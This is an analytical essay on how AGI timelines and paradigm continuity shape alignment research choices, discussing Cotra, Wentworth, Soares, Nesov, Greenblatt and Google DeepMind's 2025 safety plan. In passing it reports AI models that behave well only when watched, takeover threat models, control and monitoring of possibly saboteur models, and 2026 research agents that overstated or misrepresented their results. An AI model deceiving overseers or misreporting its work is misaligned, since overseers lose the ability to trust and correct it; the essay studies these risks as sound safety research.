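The closest precedent was the experiment that Christiano led and that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. They collected people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, trained one model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions to train another model to write summaries. The resulting summaries were better than those the posters had written themselves. When the researchers pushed the training too far, however, the model produced strange, repetitive text that the predictor rated highly. They prevented this by penalising the model for straying too far from human examples. Cotra considered the experiment only a first step, because people could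 still judge the summaries themselves.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants answered exam questions outside their expertise, and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. They could discuss each question with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better with this help than alone, and also better than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. This is encouraging for a method as simple as conversation. But the experiment measured people's answers, and did not show that a model trained on those answers would perform as well as it could. It also did not test a model that had an incentive to mislead people.

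In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied opponents that do have such a reason. They measured how AI models of different strengths performed in four games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. From the results they estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. They set the gap in ability at 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the stronger player scores about ten times as much as the weaker. Oversight succeeded in an estimated 52% of cases in a debate game, but only 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code, and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

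These estimates concern specific games, and better methods could raise them. They still give a reason to doubt that a technique that works on a slightly stronger model will work on a much stronger one, even within the same paradigm. Cotra conceded a related weakness in 2021, which was that her projects did not directly address a model that behaves well during training because it knows people are watching. But she expected milder forms of this behavior to appear first and give researchers something to study.

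### How distant the date really was

A median of 2050 left a substantial chance of a much earlier arrival, and that chance grew when Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, revised the forecast:

| Transformative AI by | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Cotra had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then develop the rest. Such a system might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do, which made training with a short horizon more plausible. Both changes lowered the computation required and moved her forecast ten years earlier, but she still assumed paradigm continuity. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she described a route to transformative AI that would need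 "very little innovation in techniques", and argued that it would probably end in an AI takeover if developers took no special precautions. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she replied that she was still fairly optimistic about it and had deliberately analysed naive training strategies.

Cotra kept her recommendation when her forecast moved earlier, but this is weak evidence that the recommendation doesn't depend on the date, since an earlier date favours quick experiments anyway. It is more informative that she already favoured them when her median was 2050. Even then, the early scenarios may have mattered more than one would guess from the median. With Christiano's tenfold weight on AI that arrives within 15 years, a 15% chance by 2036 accounts for 64% of the total weight. Cotra did not use this calculation to defend her proposal, and told Filan that her research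 ideas did not trace back to particular probabilities for particular dates.

The chance of transformative AI arriving soon did matter to Open Philanthropy's broader plans. Cotra said the most important question for its decisions was whether that chance was in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. If so, funders could support more specific work, because they might already know which institutions would build the AI and which architectures those institutions would use. When Filan asked what would change if she saw no plausible way for it to arrive within 30 years, Cotra said that broad, slow investments, such as working with high school students or teaching people to reason better, would become more attractive. Open Philanthropy would probably talk much less about AI, and the people to reach would be those whose children might become AI researchers. So without any chance of an early arrival,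 she would have given less priority to all AI-specific work, rather than moving from experiments to theory.

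## Wentworth's 2022 claim that architecture matters and dates mostly do not

John Wentworth, who had criticised Cotra's proposal, separated the choice of research from the date of AGI more sharply than she did. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he argued that the expected date should not influence which alignment research people do unless it is less than about 18 months away. In the comments he added that it would be more useful to ask which architecture will reach AGI first.

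Wentworth estimates that a team would need 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea. If a takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities) is closer than that, researchers have to use the best idea they already have. If it is further away, they have time to look for a better one, and his advice is the same whether takeoff is ten years away or a hundred.

When commenters asked where the 18-month figure came from, Wentworth said that complicated software projects generally take about that long, and that a competent team that needs longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem. He meant 18 months as an upper bound and thought the work would probably take less than six months. A commenter, sudo, asked what would change if the work took five years. Wentworth answered that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still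 mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. So the exact figure matters little, as long as implementation is quick compared with the dates people disagree about.

Recruitment has a longer threshold of about five years. The field needs experienced people who can make progress immediately if AGI is closer than that, but it can invest in brilliant beginners who need three to five years of study if AGI is further away. The commenter jacob_cannell thought that even with somewhat later dates, someone who needs five years to produce anything may arrive too late to influence AGI. He argued that most of the theory behind an AGI less than ten years away probably exists already, just as the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers built their first flyers. This is a reasonable point about the theory used to build AGI, but it applies to alignment theory only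 if developers cannot add a late idea to a system they have already designed.

Wentworth wrote that experiments and engineering might be the best way to improve basic understanding, so he did not assume that long-term research has to be theoretical. His rule therefore favours neither theory nor work on current models, and implies only that whichever is better with ten years left is also better with thirty.

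In late 2026, what a researcher should do under the rule depends on whose forecast they believe. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, less than 14 months away. A researcher who shares their view and expects a takeoff to follow quickly should already be implementing the best existing ideas, while one who shares the expert panel's view should not. AI may also have made implementation faster, and Wentworth agreed in the comments that this would shorten the period in which dates matter. If implementation now takes six months, a researcher who expects a takeoff at the end of 2027 can keep looking for better ideas until the middle of that year.

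### Theory with a median of 10 to 15 years

Wentworth worked on foundational theory without assuming that AGI was far away. In an earlier post, *The Plan*, he gave a median of 10 to 15 years until AGI and thought his programme had a better than even chance of succeeding in time.

Wentworth chose theory because he thought the field was "fundamentally confused about agency and alignment". Researchers did not know which questions to ask, which approximations were safe, or how to divide the problem into parts. They could measure a model's behavior against some standard and improve the score, but he did not think this would bring them much closer to an aligned AGI. He compared it to trying to reach the moon by building longer-range gliders.

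His own work concerned abstraction, the way a concept such as "tree" leaves out almost all the physical detail of actual trees. He wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that would measure which concepts a system contains and present them in a standard form. Researchers could use it to check whether a neural network has a concept of human values. He planned to continue with selection theorems, results about the kinds of system that evolution and training tend to produce. He hoped, for example, to explain why both so often produce modular systems.

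This programme includes some engineering. Wentworth pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first good understanding of semiconductors, and he expected most of the effort to go into making theory work in practice. Unlike most experimenters, he wanted experiments to test general ideas rather than improve particular alignment methods.

He also said that if he learned AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms efficient and then mostly apply them to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He would therefore switch from theory to work on existing kinds of AI if AGI were that close, but a median estimate of 10 to 15 years did not lead him to do so.

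Theory also has to remain useful when AI changes if it is to be worth doing at any later date. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth gives the example of Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws do not change over time. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. Wentworth studied bacteria, markets and neural networks together because he hoped to find such principles.

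Noether's theorem shows that such principles exist, but they are easier to recognise afterwards. Classical physicists also assumed that a particle always has a definite position and momentum, and the standard account of quantum mechanics abandoned this assumption. A theory of agents could turn out like Noether's theorem or like the abandoned assumption.

### Does the architecture determine the date?

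In the most popular comment on Wentworth's 2022 post, Daniel Paleka argued that when the first dangerous models arrive is closely correlated with whether they will look like current ones, and that this correlation matters more for research than Wentworth had allowed. He gave the example of interpretability, where methods for understanding transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Of everything Anthropic had published on interpretability in 2022, he expected only the work on superposition to have a chance of carrying over. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

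Wentworth agreed that the architecture was "a highly relevant question", but called it a separate one. He thought most people who forecast dates would do more useful work if they asked directly which architecture would take off first, or what properties it would have. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that good answers could also show AI companies how to improve their systems.

Adam Jermyn defended the use of dates, arguing that a later AGI leaves more time to replace deep learning. Wentworth agreed that date and architecture are correlated, but thought the architecture influences the date rather than the reverse. He was willing to accept the narrower claim that the time the current architecture would need to reach AGI, if nothing replaced it, helps determine which architecture gets there first.

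Jermyn replied that if humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, he would expect AGI much later, and not because he had changed his mind about the architecture. The delay would give researchers time to discover more efficient methods that nobody can implement today, so he would also expect AGI to be something other than deep learning. Wentworth did not respond.

It helps to think of a race between the current paradigm and its best replacement. The winner determines both the date and the architecture, so neither has to cause the other. The numbers below are invented:

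| Situation | Current paradigm would need | Replacement would need | AGI arrives in | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years | Current paradigm |
| Someone finds a much better method | 10 years | 7 years | 7 years | Replacement |
| Data runs short | 25 years | 20 years | 20 years | Replacement |
| Nobody can make chips | Never | 40 years | 40 years | Replacement |

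Jermyn is right that something other than the choice of architecture can change the date, and that the architecture may change as a result. But the date is still a poor substitute for the architecture, as Wentworth argues. The replacement architecture prevails in three of these cases, and in one of them AGI arrives earlier than it otherwise would. Christiano similarly declined to tell AI Impacts whether a non-prosaic AGI would come sooner or later.

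The direction of causation matters less for choosing a project than this exchange suggests, because even a correlation between AGI's date and paradigm continuity is informative. Suppose an experiment on language models is worth 10 if the current paradigm continues and 1 if it does not, while a piece of theory is worth 6 either way. If the paradigm has a 90% chance of continuing when AGI is early and a 50% chance when it is late, the experiment has an expected value of 9.1 in the early case and 5.5 in the late case. A researcher who knew only the date should choose the experiment if AGI is early and theory if it is late. But if the researcher also knew that the paradigm would continue, the experiment would be worth 10 at either date, so the date would not affect the choice.

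Paleka's correlation is therefore a good reason to consider dates while the architecture is uncertain. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that once the architecture is known, the date has no further effect until the last 18 months, but whether this is true depends on lead time.

### Research that needs many years in sequence

A researcher with ten years left can ignore the date only if an unfinished research programme would still help. Sudo objected that some research, such as work on defining agency, may take a long time to produce any benefit. Wentworth called this a crux. He expected useful theory to solve problems that block many different approaches, so each solution would be useful long before the programme was complete. For example, he expected his own work on abstraction to improve interpretability tools. He doubted that defining agency was the right thing to work on if it did not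 help other approaches in this way.

The table compares three lines of research, again with invented numbers. Experiments produce one unit of value a year, gradual theory produces two, and all-or-nothing theory produces nothing for 25 years and then 100 units. In each case the researchers have to stop 18 months before AGI arrives so they can implement what they have.

| AGI arrives in | Experiments | Gradual theory | All-or-nothing theory |
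|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 years | 8.5 | 17 | 0 |
| 20 years | 18.5 | 37 | 0 |
| 30 years | 28.5 | 57 | 100 |

Someone choosing between experiments and gradual theory should make the same choice whenever AGI arrives, which is consistent with Wentworth's rule. But if the alternative to experiments is all-or-nothing theory, they should prefer experiments if AGI is 20 years away and theory if it is 30. The rule clearly fails in this case, because Wentworth thought the difference between 20 and 30 years hardly mattered.

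Nate Soares of MIRI has described alignment in a way that comes closer to the all-or-nothing case. In his toy model, the problem takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are hired. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but anything that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if the parallel work is complete.

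Soares presented this as a simplification and used it to criticise researchers who speed up AI in order to have better models to study. His reasons for expecting long stretches of sequential work were historical, and he did not derive the 25 years from data. Some theories, such as general relativity, seem to have required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. A field may also adopt slightly wrong concepts, train a new generation in them, and wait for that generation to find better ones. He thought observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people, whereas theory tends to need more sequential work.

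In Soares's model, a researcher who learns that AGI will probably come in ten years gains nothing by switching to the parallel work on present models. Alignment requires all 1,000 person-years, so the 900 that people can do in parallel are useless without the other 100. It makes more sense to keep working on theory and hope that AGI comes later than expected. Soares wrote that when he assumed things would go well, he expected AGI to come later than his median estimate.

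If AGI is near, that therefore favours work on current models only if the work would help without a finished theory. Cotra believed it would, because the first reasonable method might work once people had enough practical skill. Soares and Wentworth were much more doubtful, and their doubts did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

All of these calculations assume that people do the research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that an agenda that would take people decades can be worth starting even if AGI is only a few years away, because AIs could finish it. People will have to tell those AIs what to work on, which will be easier if they have already developed an agenda far enough to explain it and judge its promise. Otherwise they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement. Nesov thought this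 applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do, could more plausibly be useful soon without AIs having to finish the work.

On this view, people no longer have to finish the theory before AGI arrives. Instead, they have to make enough progress to give useful directions, someone has to put AIs to work on the agenda, and the AIs have to complete it correctly in time. If these steps had chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the agenda would have a 10% chance of success, which is poor but far better than the near-zero chance of people finishing it alone.

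Commenters objected to each step. Nikola Jurkovic said that AI companies might not devote computing time to an agenda their leaders do not respect. He concluded that theorists should try to make their agendas credible and postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. Wentworth replied that the companies' leaders would hardly matter, because no company was far ahead of its rivals and at least one would probably keep selling access to a nearly leading model, so anyone would be able to direct AI researchers. Lucas Teixeira answered that AI companies control most of the computing power and might keep more of it for their own research once AI could do that research. Ruthenis added that they might also stop selling their best models, and that a 90-day lag would become a large gap in ability if progress sped up.

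Charbel-Raphaël disagreed with the title of Nesov's post. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, since it takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work. Passing on a mistaken theory could even steer AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before.

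A tenfold loss in value would not settle the matter by itself, because theory that had been twenty times as valuable as an experiment would still be twice as valuable. But Nesov's argument shows only that unfinished theory keeps some value when the date is near, not that theory is the best use of the remaining time.

In Soares's model, another difficulty is that AI may provide more researchers but not faster ones. If a piece of work takes 25 years of sequential thinking at human speed, a thousand copies thinking at that speed would still need 25 years, while a single copy thinking ten times as fast would need two and a half. The commenter Mis-Understandings raised a related concern and concluded that, before a handover, people should concentrate on finding out whether an approach can work at all and on developing ways to check the results.

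### How well AI did research in 2026

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* appeared in April 2025, when there was little evidence about what research AIs could do. Three sets of results from 2026 show which parts of handing research over to AIs might work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the whole process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

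The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, concluded that they were wrong, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. It also left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and caught many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

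The study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the particular model and software probably aren't the main explanation. The test was also somewhat harder than the handover Nesov had in mind, because the agent received only a question. A theorist could also pass on partial results, failed approaches and a description of what a good answer would look like, which might help an agent that gives up too easily.

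*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a new method. The models had to match a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a serious problem for a handover, because the person reading an AI's report on an alignment theory may have no experiment to check it against.

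Agents did much better on shorter, better-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Longer tasks needed more supervision. According to Fortune (2026), people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

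A foundational agenda takes years, so none of these results suggests that AI could have taken one over in 2026. But they do not rule this out for 2027. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and newer models have already replaced the ones that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had recently been 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. AI can evidently speed up research a great deal before it can run a whole project.

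AI is much stronger at theory when the question is precise, as its recent mathematical proofs show. A computer can check some of these proofs line by line, which removes the problem of overstated results. Wentworth complained that nobody knew which questions to ask about alignment, and choosing questions and recognising good answers are close to the skills that the agents in the Kirgis study lacked. If AI does lack these skills, the best preparation for handing the research over to it would be to turn vague ideas about agents into exact conjectures. An agenda could then progress very quickly, whereas with only intuitions AI would have little to work with and people would have no good way to judge its results.

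### A new paradigm before or after the handover

Wentworth supports using AI for research but does not think people can hand over the whole problem. In the comments on another of his posts, he argued about this with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wentworth uses "paradigm" to mean both the methods of alignment research and the design of AI systems, so the argument concerned changes to both.

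Greenblatt began by questioning whether alignment has a hard central problem. In many fields, most of the work consists of small improvements that combine easily. One person can improve a language model's training data, another its architecture, and a third the speed of its code, and the gains roughly multiply. He gave medicine and computer chess as further examples. If alignment is similar, experiments on current models can add up to a solution without a conceptual breakthrough.

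Wentworth replied that fields look like this only after someone has solved their central problem, as had happened in deep learning but not in alignment. Greenblatt answered that many people in deep learning had failed to notice when the central problem was solved, so it can be reasonable to bet on methods that do not obviously suffice. A mechanical engineer offered some support for each side. The hard part of designing a surgical robot, the engineer said, is often finding out what it has to do, and excellent components cannot make up for getting that wrong. But robotics as a whole has advanced more through many small improvements.

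Wentworth thought it was obvious that alignment would need a new paradigm before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected Greenblatt to disagree mainly about whether the new paradigm would come before or after AI took over most of the research. Greenblatt did think it might come after. He thought people might be able to use current methods until AI could replace them at every intellectual task, and then let the AI handle later problems. He guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and he was open to arguments for a considerably lower figure.

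Wentworth mainly objected that the order should not matter, because people will have to understand the next paradigm either way. He worried about "slop", research that looks good on a quick reading but is wrong. An AI could produce an alignment method that works on current systems and fails on their successors. Only someone who already understood what would carry over could tell that it would fail, so people would have to solve the hardest part of the problem before they could safely hand it over to an AI.

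Greenblatt thought people could judge the AI instead of the method. They might test its judgement and honesty on other questions, then decide whether to trust it with this one, as they might trust another group of people without checking all their work. Wentworth did not think this would be safe with an AI, because people would still have to distinguish good work from slop and ensure that the AI's more powerful successors stayed aligned.

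The 2026 results partly support both of them. When Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a question that experts had already studied for months, the experts could see that its judgement was poor. This was a small, successful version of the test that Greenblatt needs. But the agent was not trying to deceive anyone, and its reviewers already knew what a good answer looked like, which nobody will when an AI presents a way to align superintelligence. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. This suggests that AI can take over a great deal of research before a new paradigm arrives, as Greenblatt expected, but not that AI can produce the new paradigm.

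By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had narrowed. Greenblatt agreed that the most powerful AI physically possible would very likely not use machine learning. But he argued that developers might first reach AI far beyond human ability with something like deep learning, and could decide to stay with it so that existing safety methods would still apply. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely and was not sure it would work even in principle.

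The argument also affects how long the current paradigm has to last for experiments on today's language models to be useful. If Greenblatt is right, it only has to last until AI can replace human researchers, and if that happens in 2027, there is little time for another paradigm to displace it. If Wentworth is right, people need results that still hold after AI takes over the research, for systems that AI itself may design. An early date does not make those systems any more likely to resemble current ones.

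## Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

Google DeepMind's safety plan is close to the approach Greenblatt defended. It relies on methods suited to today's AI and leaves superintelligence for later, when already aligned AI systems would help align their successors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats when AGI will arrive and whether the current paradigm will continue as separate assumptions, each with its own evidence and consequences for research. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the announcement published on 2 April 2025, says AGI "could be here within the coming years".

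Google DeepMind's plan concerns "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It focuses on two dangers: people misusing such a system, and a misaligned system knowingly causing harm its developers did not intend. The plan includes two defences against misalignment. The first is to try to train an aligned model. People may not be able to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so they use AI to help, an approach called amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model can point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second defence assumes that this training has failed. Developers restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a saboteur.

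The plan rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Content | Consequence for research |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Developers will keep building the leading AI systems within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future | An "anytime" approach; ways to supervise systems that learn |
| No human ceiling | AI can keep improving after it matches the most capable people | AI has to help supervise AI |
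| Uncertain timelines | Exceptional AGI may arrive by 2030 or much later | An "anytime" approach; slower research is out of scope |
| Potential for acceleration | AI that does AI research may speed up progress | An "anytime" approach; AI has to speed up safety research too |
| Approximate continuity | Ability does not jump when inputs such as computation rise gradually | Testing methods as models improve |

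### Two steps to the "anytime" approach

An anytime approach is one that a company could quickly put into practice whenever necessary. It is the opposite of the all-or-nothing theory in the earlier example, which produces nothing for 25 years.

Shah and colleagues give three arguments for their anytime approach, which concentrates on safety measures that fit easily into the present training process. It leaves out foundational research that could take many years, even though such research might make AI safer in the end. In the extended abstract and the section on timelines, they argue that powerful AI may arrive by 2030, so a company needs measures it can use if that happens. In the section on the paradigm, however, they call the anytime approach the "key influence" of assuming that the current paradigm continues. They argue that highly capable AI is most likely to come from this paradigm,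 so developers have to be prepared in case it does. In the section on acceleration, they add that developers may have very little time to react once AI speeds up AI research.

Someone who read only the extended abstract would probably think the paper justifies research on current models solely by how soon AGI might arrive. The abstract's list of background assumptions leaves out paradigm continuation and mentions the current paradigm only in passing, under the heading about a human ceiling on AI capabilities.

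The full argument needs two steps:

1. Powerful AI may arrive soon, so safety measures have to be ready soon.
2. If it arrives soon, developers will probably build it much as they build AI now, so the measures have to fit the present training process.

An early date for AGI is a reason to prepare safety measures that a company can install quickly, while paradigm continuity is a reason to design those measures for neural networks. If AGI arrived in 2029 as a completely different kind of program, a company would still want measures it could install quickly, but a better way to train LLMs might be useless to it. If developers stayed with neural networks and reached AGI in 2055, the measures would have to suit neural networks, but researchers could first spend twenty years learning how those networks work. The argument from acceleration concerns the time available to react, so it supports preparing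 measures that can be installed quickly but not designing them for neural networks.

The research that Shah and colleagues leave out also shows that short timelines affect their choices independently of paradigm continuity. They name three slower lines of research that they still consider worth funding: agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification. The science of deep learning depends on the current paradigm as much as any research could. Expecting that paradigm to continue makes this research more attractive, so only short timelines can explain why it is out of scope.

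| | Usable soon | May take many years |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends heavily on the current paradigm** | Training LLMs with amplified oversight | Science of deep learning |
| **Depends on it less** | Restricting an AI's access to files and networks | Agent foundations |

The plan includes both of the quick examples and neither of the slow ones, so speed is the criterion for inclusion. How much of the quick work will still be useful later depends on paradigm continuity.

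Shah and colleagues consider AGI by 2030 "plausible" and do not say how likely it is. Their argument doesn't need a high probability, because a company that might build AGI by 2030 needs some safety measures for that case even if it expects AGI much later. They recognise that this reasoning depends on their position, and describe their focus as appropriate for the main safety approach of a leading AI developer. Part of the case for quick work on current models therefore applies only to these companies. An academic or other outside researcher who also believes in short timelines and paradigm continuity has no such obligation, and could reasonably choose to work on later scenarios.

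Zvi Mowshowitz thought this division of labour would leave the slow research undone. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a critique of the paper, he called giving up on longer-term investments "a major mistake if done collectively". Universities would be the natural place for such work, but he thought they lacked the speed, resources and willingness to take risks. Safety charities could fund only so much of it, and Google seemed to him a great place to do it. He did not dispute that a company needs an anytime plan, but he objected to treating that need as a reason to neglect everything else.

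### A paradigm that is hard to leave

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as one in which developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and invent algorithms that do this more efficiently. Their definition also covers the surrounding software that lets models use tools and act as agents. Shah and colleagues say the assumption that this paradigm will continue would fail if, for example, the dominant systems made minimal use of learning, as the expert systems of the 1980s did, or were uploaded minds, meaning working copies of human minds on a computer.

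This is the widest of the borders described at the start, and LeCun's proposed design would fall well inside it.

A definition this wide makes continuity easier to defend, since almost any rival that learns from data counts as a continuation. It also makes continuity less informative about transfer. The invented numbers below compare a safety method that reads a model's written reasoning with a general method for judging a learning system's actions:

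| How the first AGI works | Chance | Transfer of the method that reads reasoning | Transfer of the method that judges actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM that reasons in text | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Another kind of neural network | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Learning or search without neural networks | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Almost no learning or search | 8% | 0% | 0% |

If "the current paradigm" means only LLMs that reason in text, continuity has a 50% chance of holding, and 90% of the first method transfers if it does. Under the wide definition, the chance of continuity rises to 92%, but the expected transfer if it holds falls to 52%. The overall expected transfer is 48% either way, because the definition doesn't change which systems people will build. The choice of definition matters less for the method that judges actions, whose expected transfer if continuity holds falls only from 80% to 73%.

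The main conclusion Shah and colleagues draw from their assumption does fit the wide definition. If future AI learns and searches, developers need a reliable signal of which actions are good, and amplified oversight is meant to supply one. This reasoning would apply to most systems that people train by rating the systems' actions.

Other parts of the plan depend on narrower features of current AI. Shah and colleagues limit its scope to abilities that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) acquire through gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. They also defer the risk of "goal drift", in which a model reasons so powerfully after training that it changes its own concepts and, with them, its goals. One of their reasons is that current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning to make training efficient.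 They suggest that reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift may require significant architectural innovation. But a neural network with a new architecture would still belong to the current paradigm as they define it, so their assumption that the paradigm will continue could hold even if a new architecture removed this reason for deferring goal drift.

DeepMind's safety team has since studied one such change. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that monitors can learn from a model's written reasoning because, on a hard task, the model needs to write down its steps to get the answer right, so relevant information has to appear in the text. An architecture that did more of its reasoning internally would weaken this argument. The team therefore developed a measure, opaque serial depth, that estimates how far the argument still applies to a new architecture,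 and examined a model that, unlike ordinary LLMs, generates text by diffusion. Researchers can learn more about the future of text monitoring from this work than from a forecast that the paradigm will continue, because the work concerns whether models need to write down their reasoning, which monitoring depends on.

### Evidence for the years to 2030

Shah and colleagues consider two ways their assumption about the paradigm could be false. Progress within the current paradigm could become very slow before AI can cause severe harm, or a new paradigm could replace it. They make three claims against each possibility.

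| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| **Against a stall** | |
| 1. Past progress came from more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms | Computation for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 |
| 2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing as fast for five years | Power, chips, data and processing delays should not prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 |
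| 3. This growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable | It has done so reliably until now |
| **Against a replacement** | |
| 4. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise | The cost of training the leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024 |
| 5. Continued progress reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives | Alternatives are riskier, take longer to pay off, and could make existing investments worthless |
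| 6. No mature alternative shows similar promise | The authors know of none |

The paper treats the first claim as strongly supported and the third as reasonably supported. It concedes that the sixth is not decisive, because science has had many paradigm changes and DeepMind's researchers cannot know of every alternative. It also gives a counterargument to the fifth, which is that companies have more reason to look for a cheaper method as training becomes more expensive.

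The evidence against a stall covers only the five years to 2030. Shah and colleagues chose this period because they could make informed estimates about it and because planning much further ahead is difficult. They expect the paradigm to last longer but do not make a comparable case for the later years.

The evidence for continuity would be hard to extend far beyond 2030. Fourfold annual growth multiplies computation by about 1,000 in five years, and another fifteen years at that rate would multiply it by a further billion. Continuing the trend to 2030 would already require developers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so growth has to slow eventually, and the incentive to find a cheaper method would increase in the meantime. The six claims therefore support continuity well if AGI arrives by 2030 but much less if it arrives in 2045, even though the paper lists timelines and continuity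 as separate assumptions.

The evidence for a near date also depends partly on the paradigm. Shah and colleagues cite Cotra's forecasts, which assume that methods much like present ones will be enough. They also cite Tom Davidson, who deliberately ignored how developers might build AGI and reasoned from the record of other technologies. He estimated an 8% chance by 2036, about half of Cotra's 2020 figure for that year and less than a quarter of her 2022 figure. She and Davidson were forecasting slightly different things, but the comparison suggests that a view about how developers will build AGI can make the expected date much earlier.

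The timeline assumption is more modest than the one about paradigm continuation, since it states only that a wide range of dates is plausible. When co-author Samuel Albanie discussed the assumptions on the podcast AXRP (2025), paradigm continuation took almost 15 minutes and timelines just over two. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that timelines are uncertain. He also found the defence of paradigm continuation convincing, though he was less confident about it than the authors were.

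### What happens to the plan if an assumption fails

If AI progress stalled, much of the research would become less relevant, but Shah and colleagues expect the plan to "fail relatively gracefully". If AI stops improving before it can cause severe harm, there is much less need for measures to prevent it. It would be more serious if a new paradigm replaced the current one, because AI could still become dangerous while many parts of the plan no longer applied. Shah and colleagues write that they would then have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

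They do not list a later date as a failure, since their assumption already allows for one. Its effects follow from the rest of their reasoning:

| What happens | Danger from AI | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm stalls | Much lower | Much of the research loses relevance, but the need for it falls too |
| A new paradigm takes over | Possibly just as high | Many measures no longer fit, and the approach needs a fundamental rethink |
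| AGI comes later, within the current paradigm | Delayed | The measures still fit, but there is less reason to leave out slow research |

If Google DeepMind expected AGI later but still within the current paradigm, its plan would broaden. Developers would still need to supervise learning systems, but they could also work on the science of deep learning and agent foundations. If it expected a new paradigm on the same timeline, much of the plan would have to change. The plan therefore favors methods that fit current models mainly because it assumes continuity, and it leaves out slower work because AGI may arrive soon.

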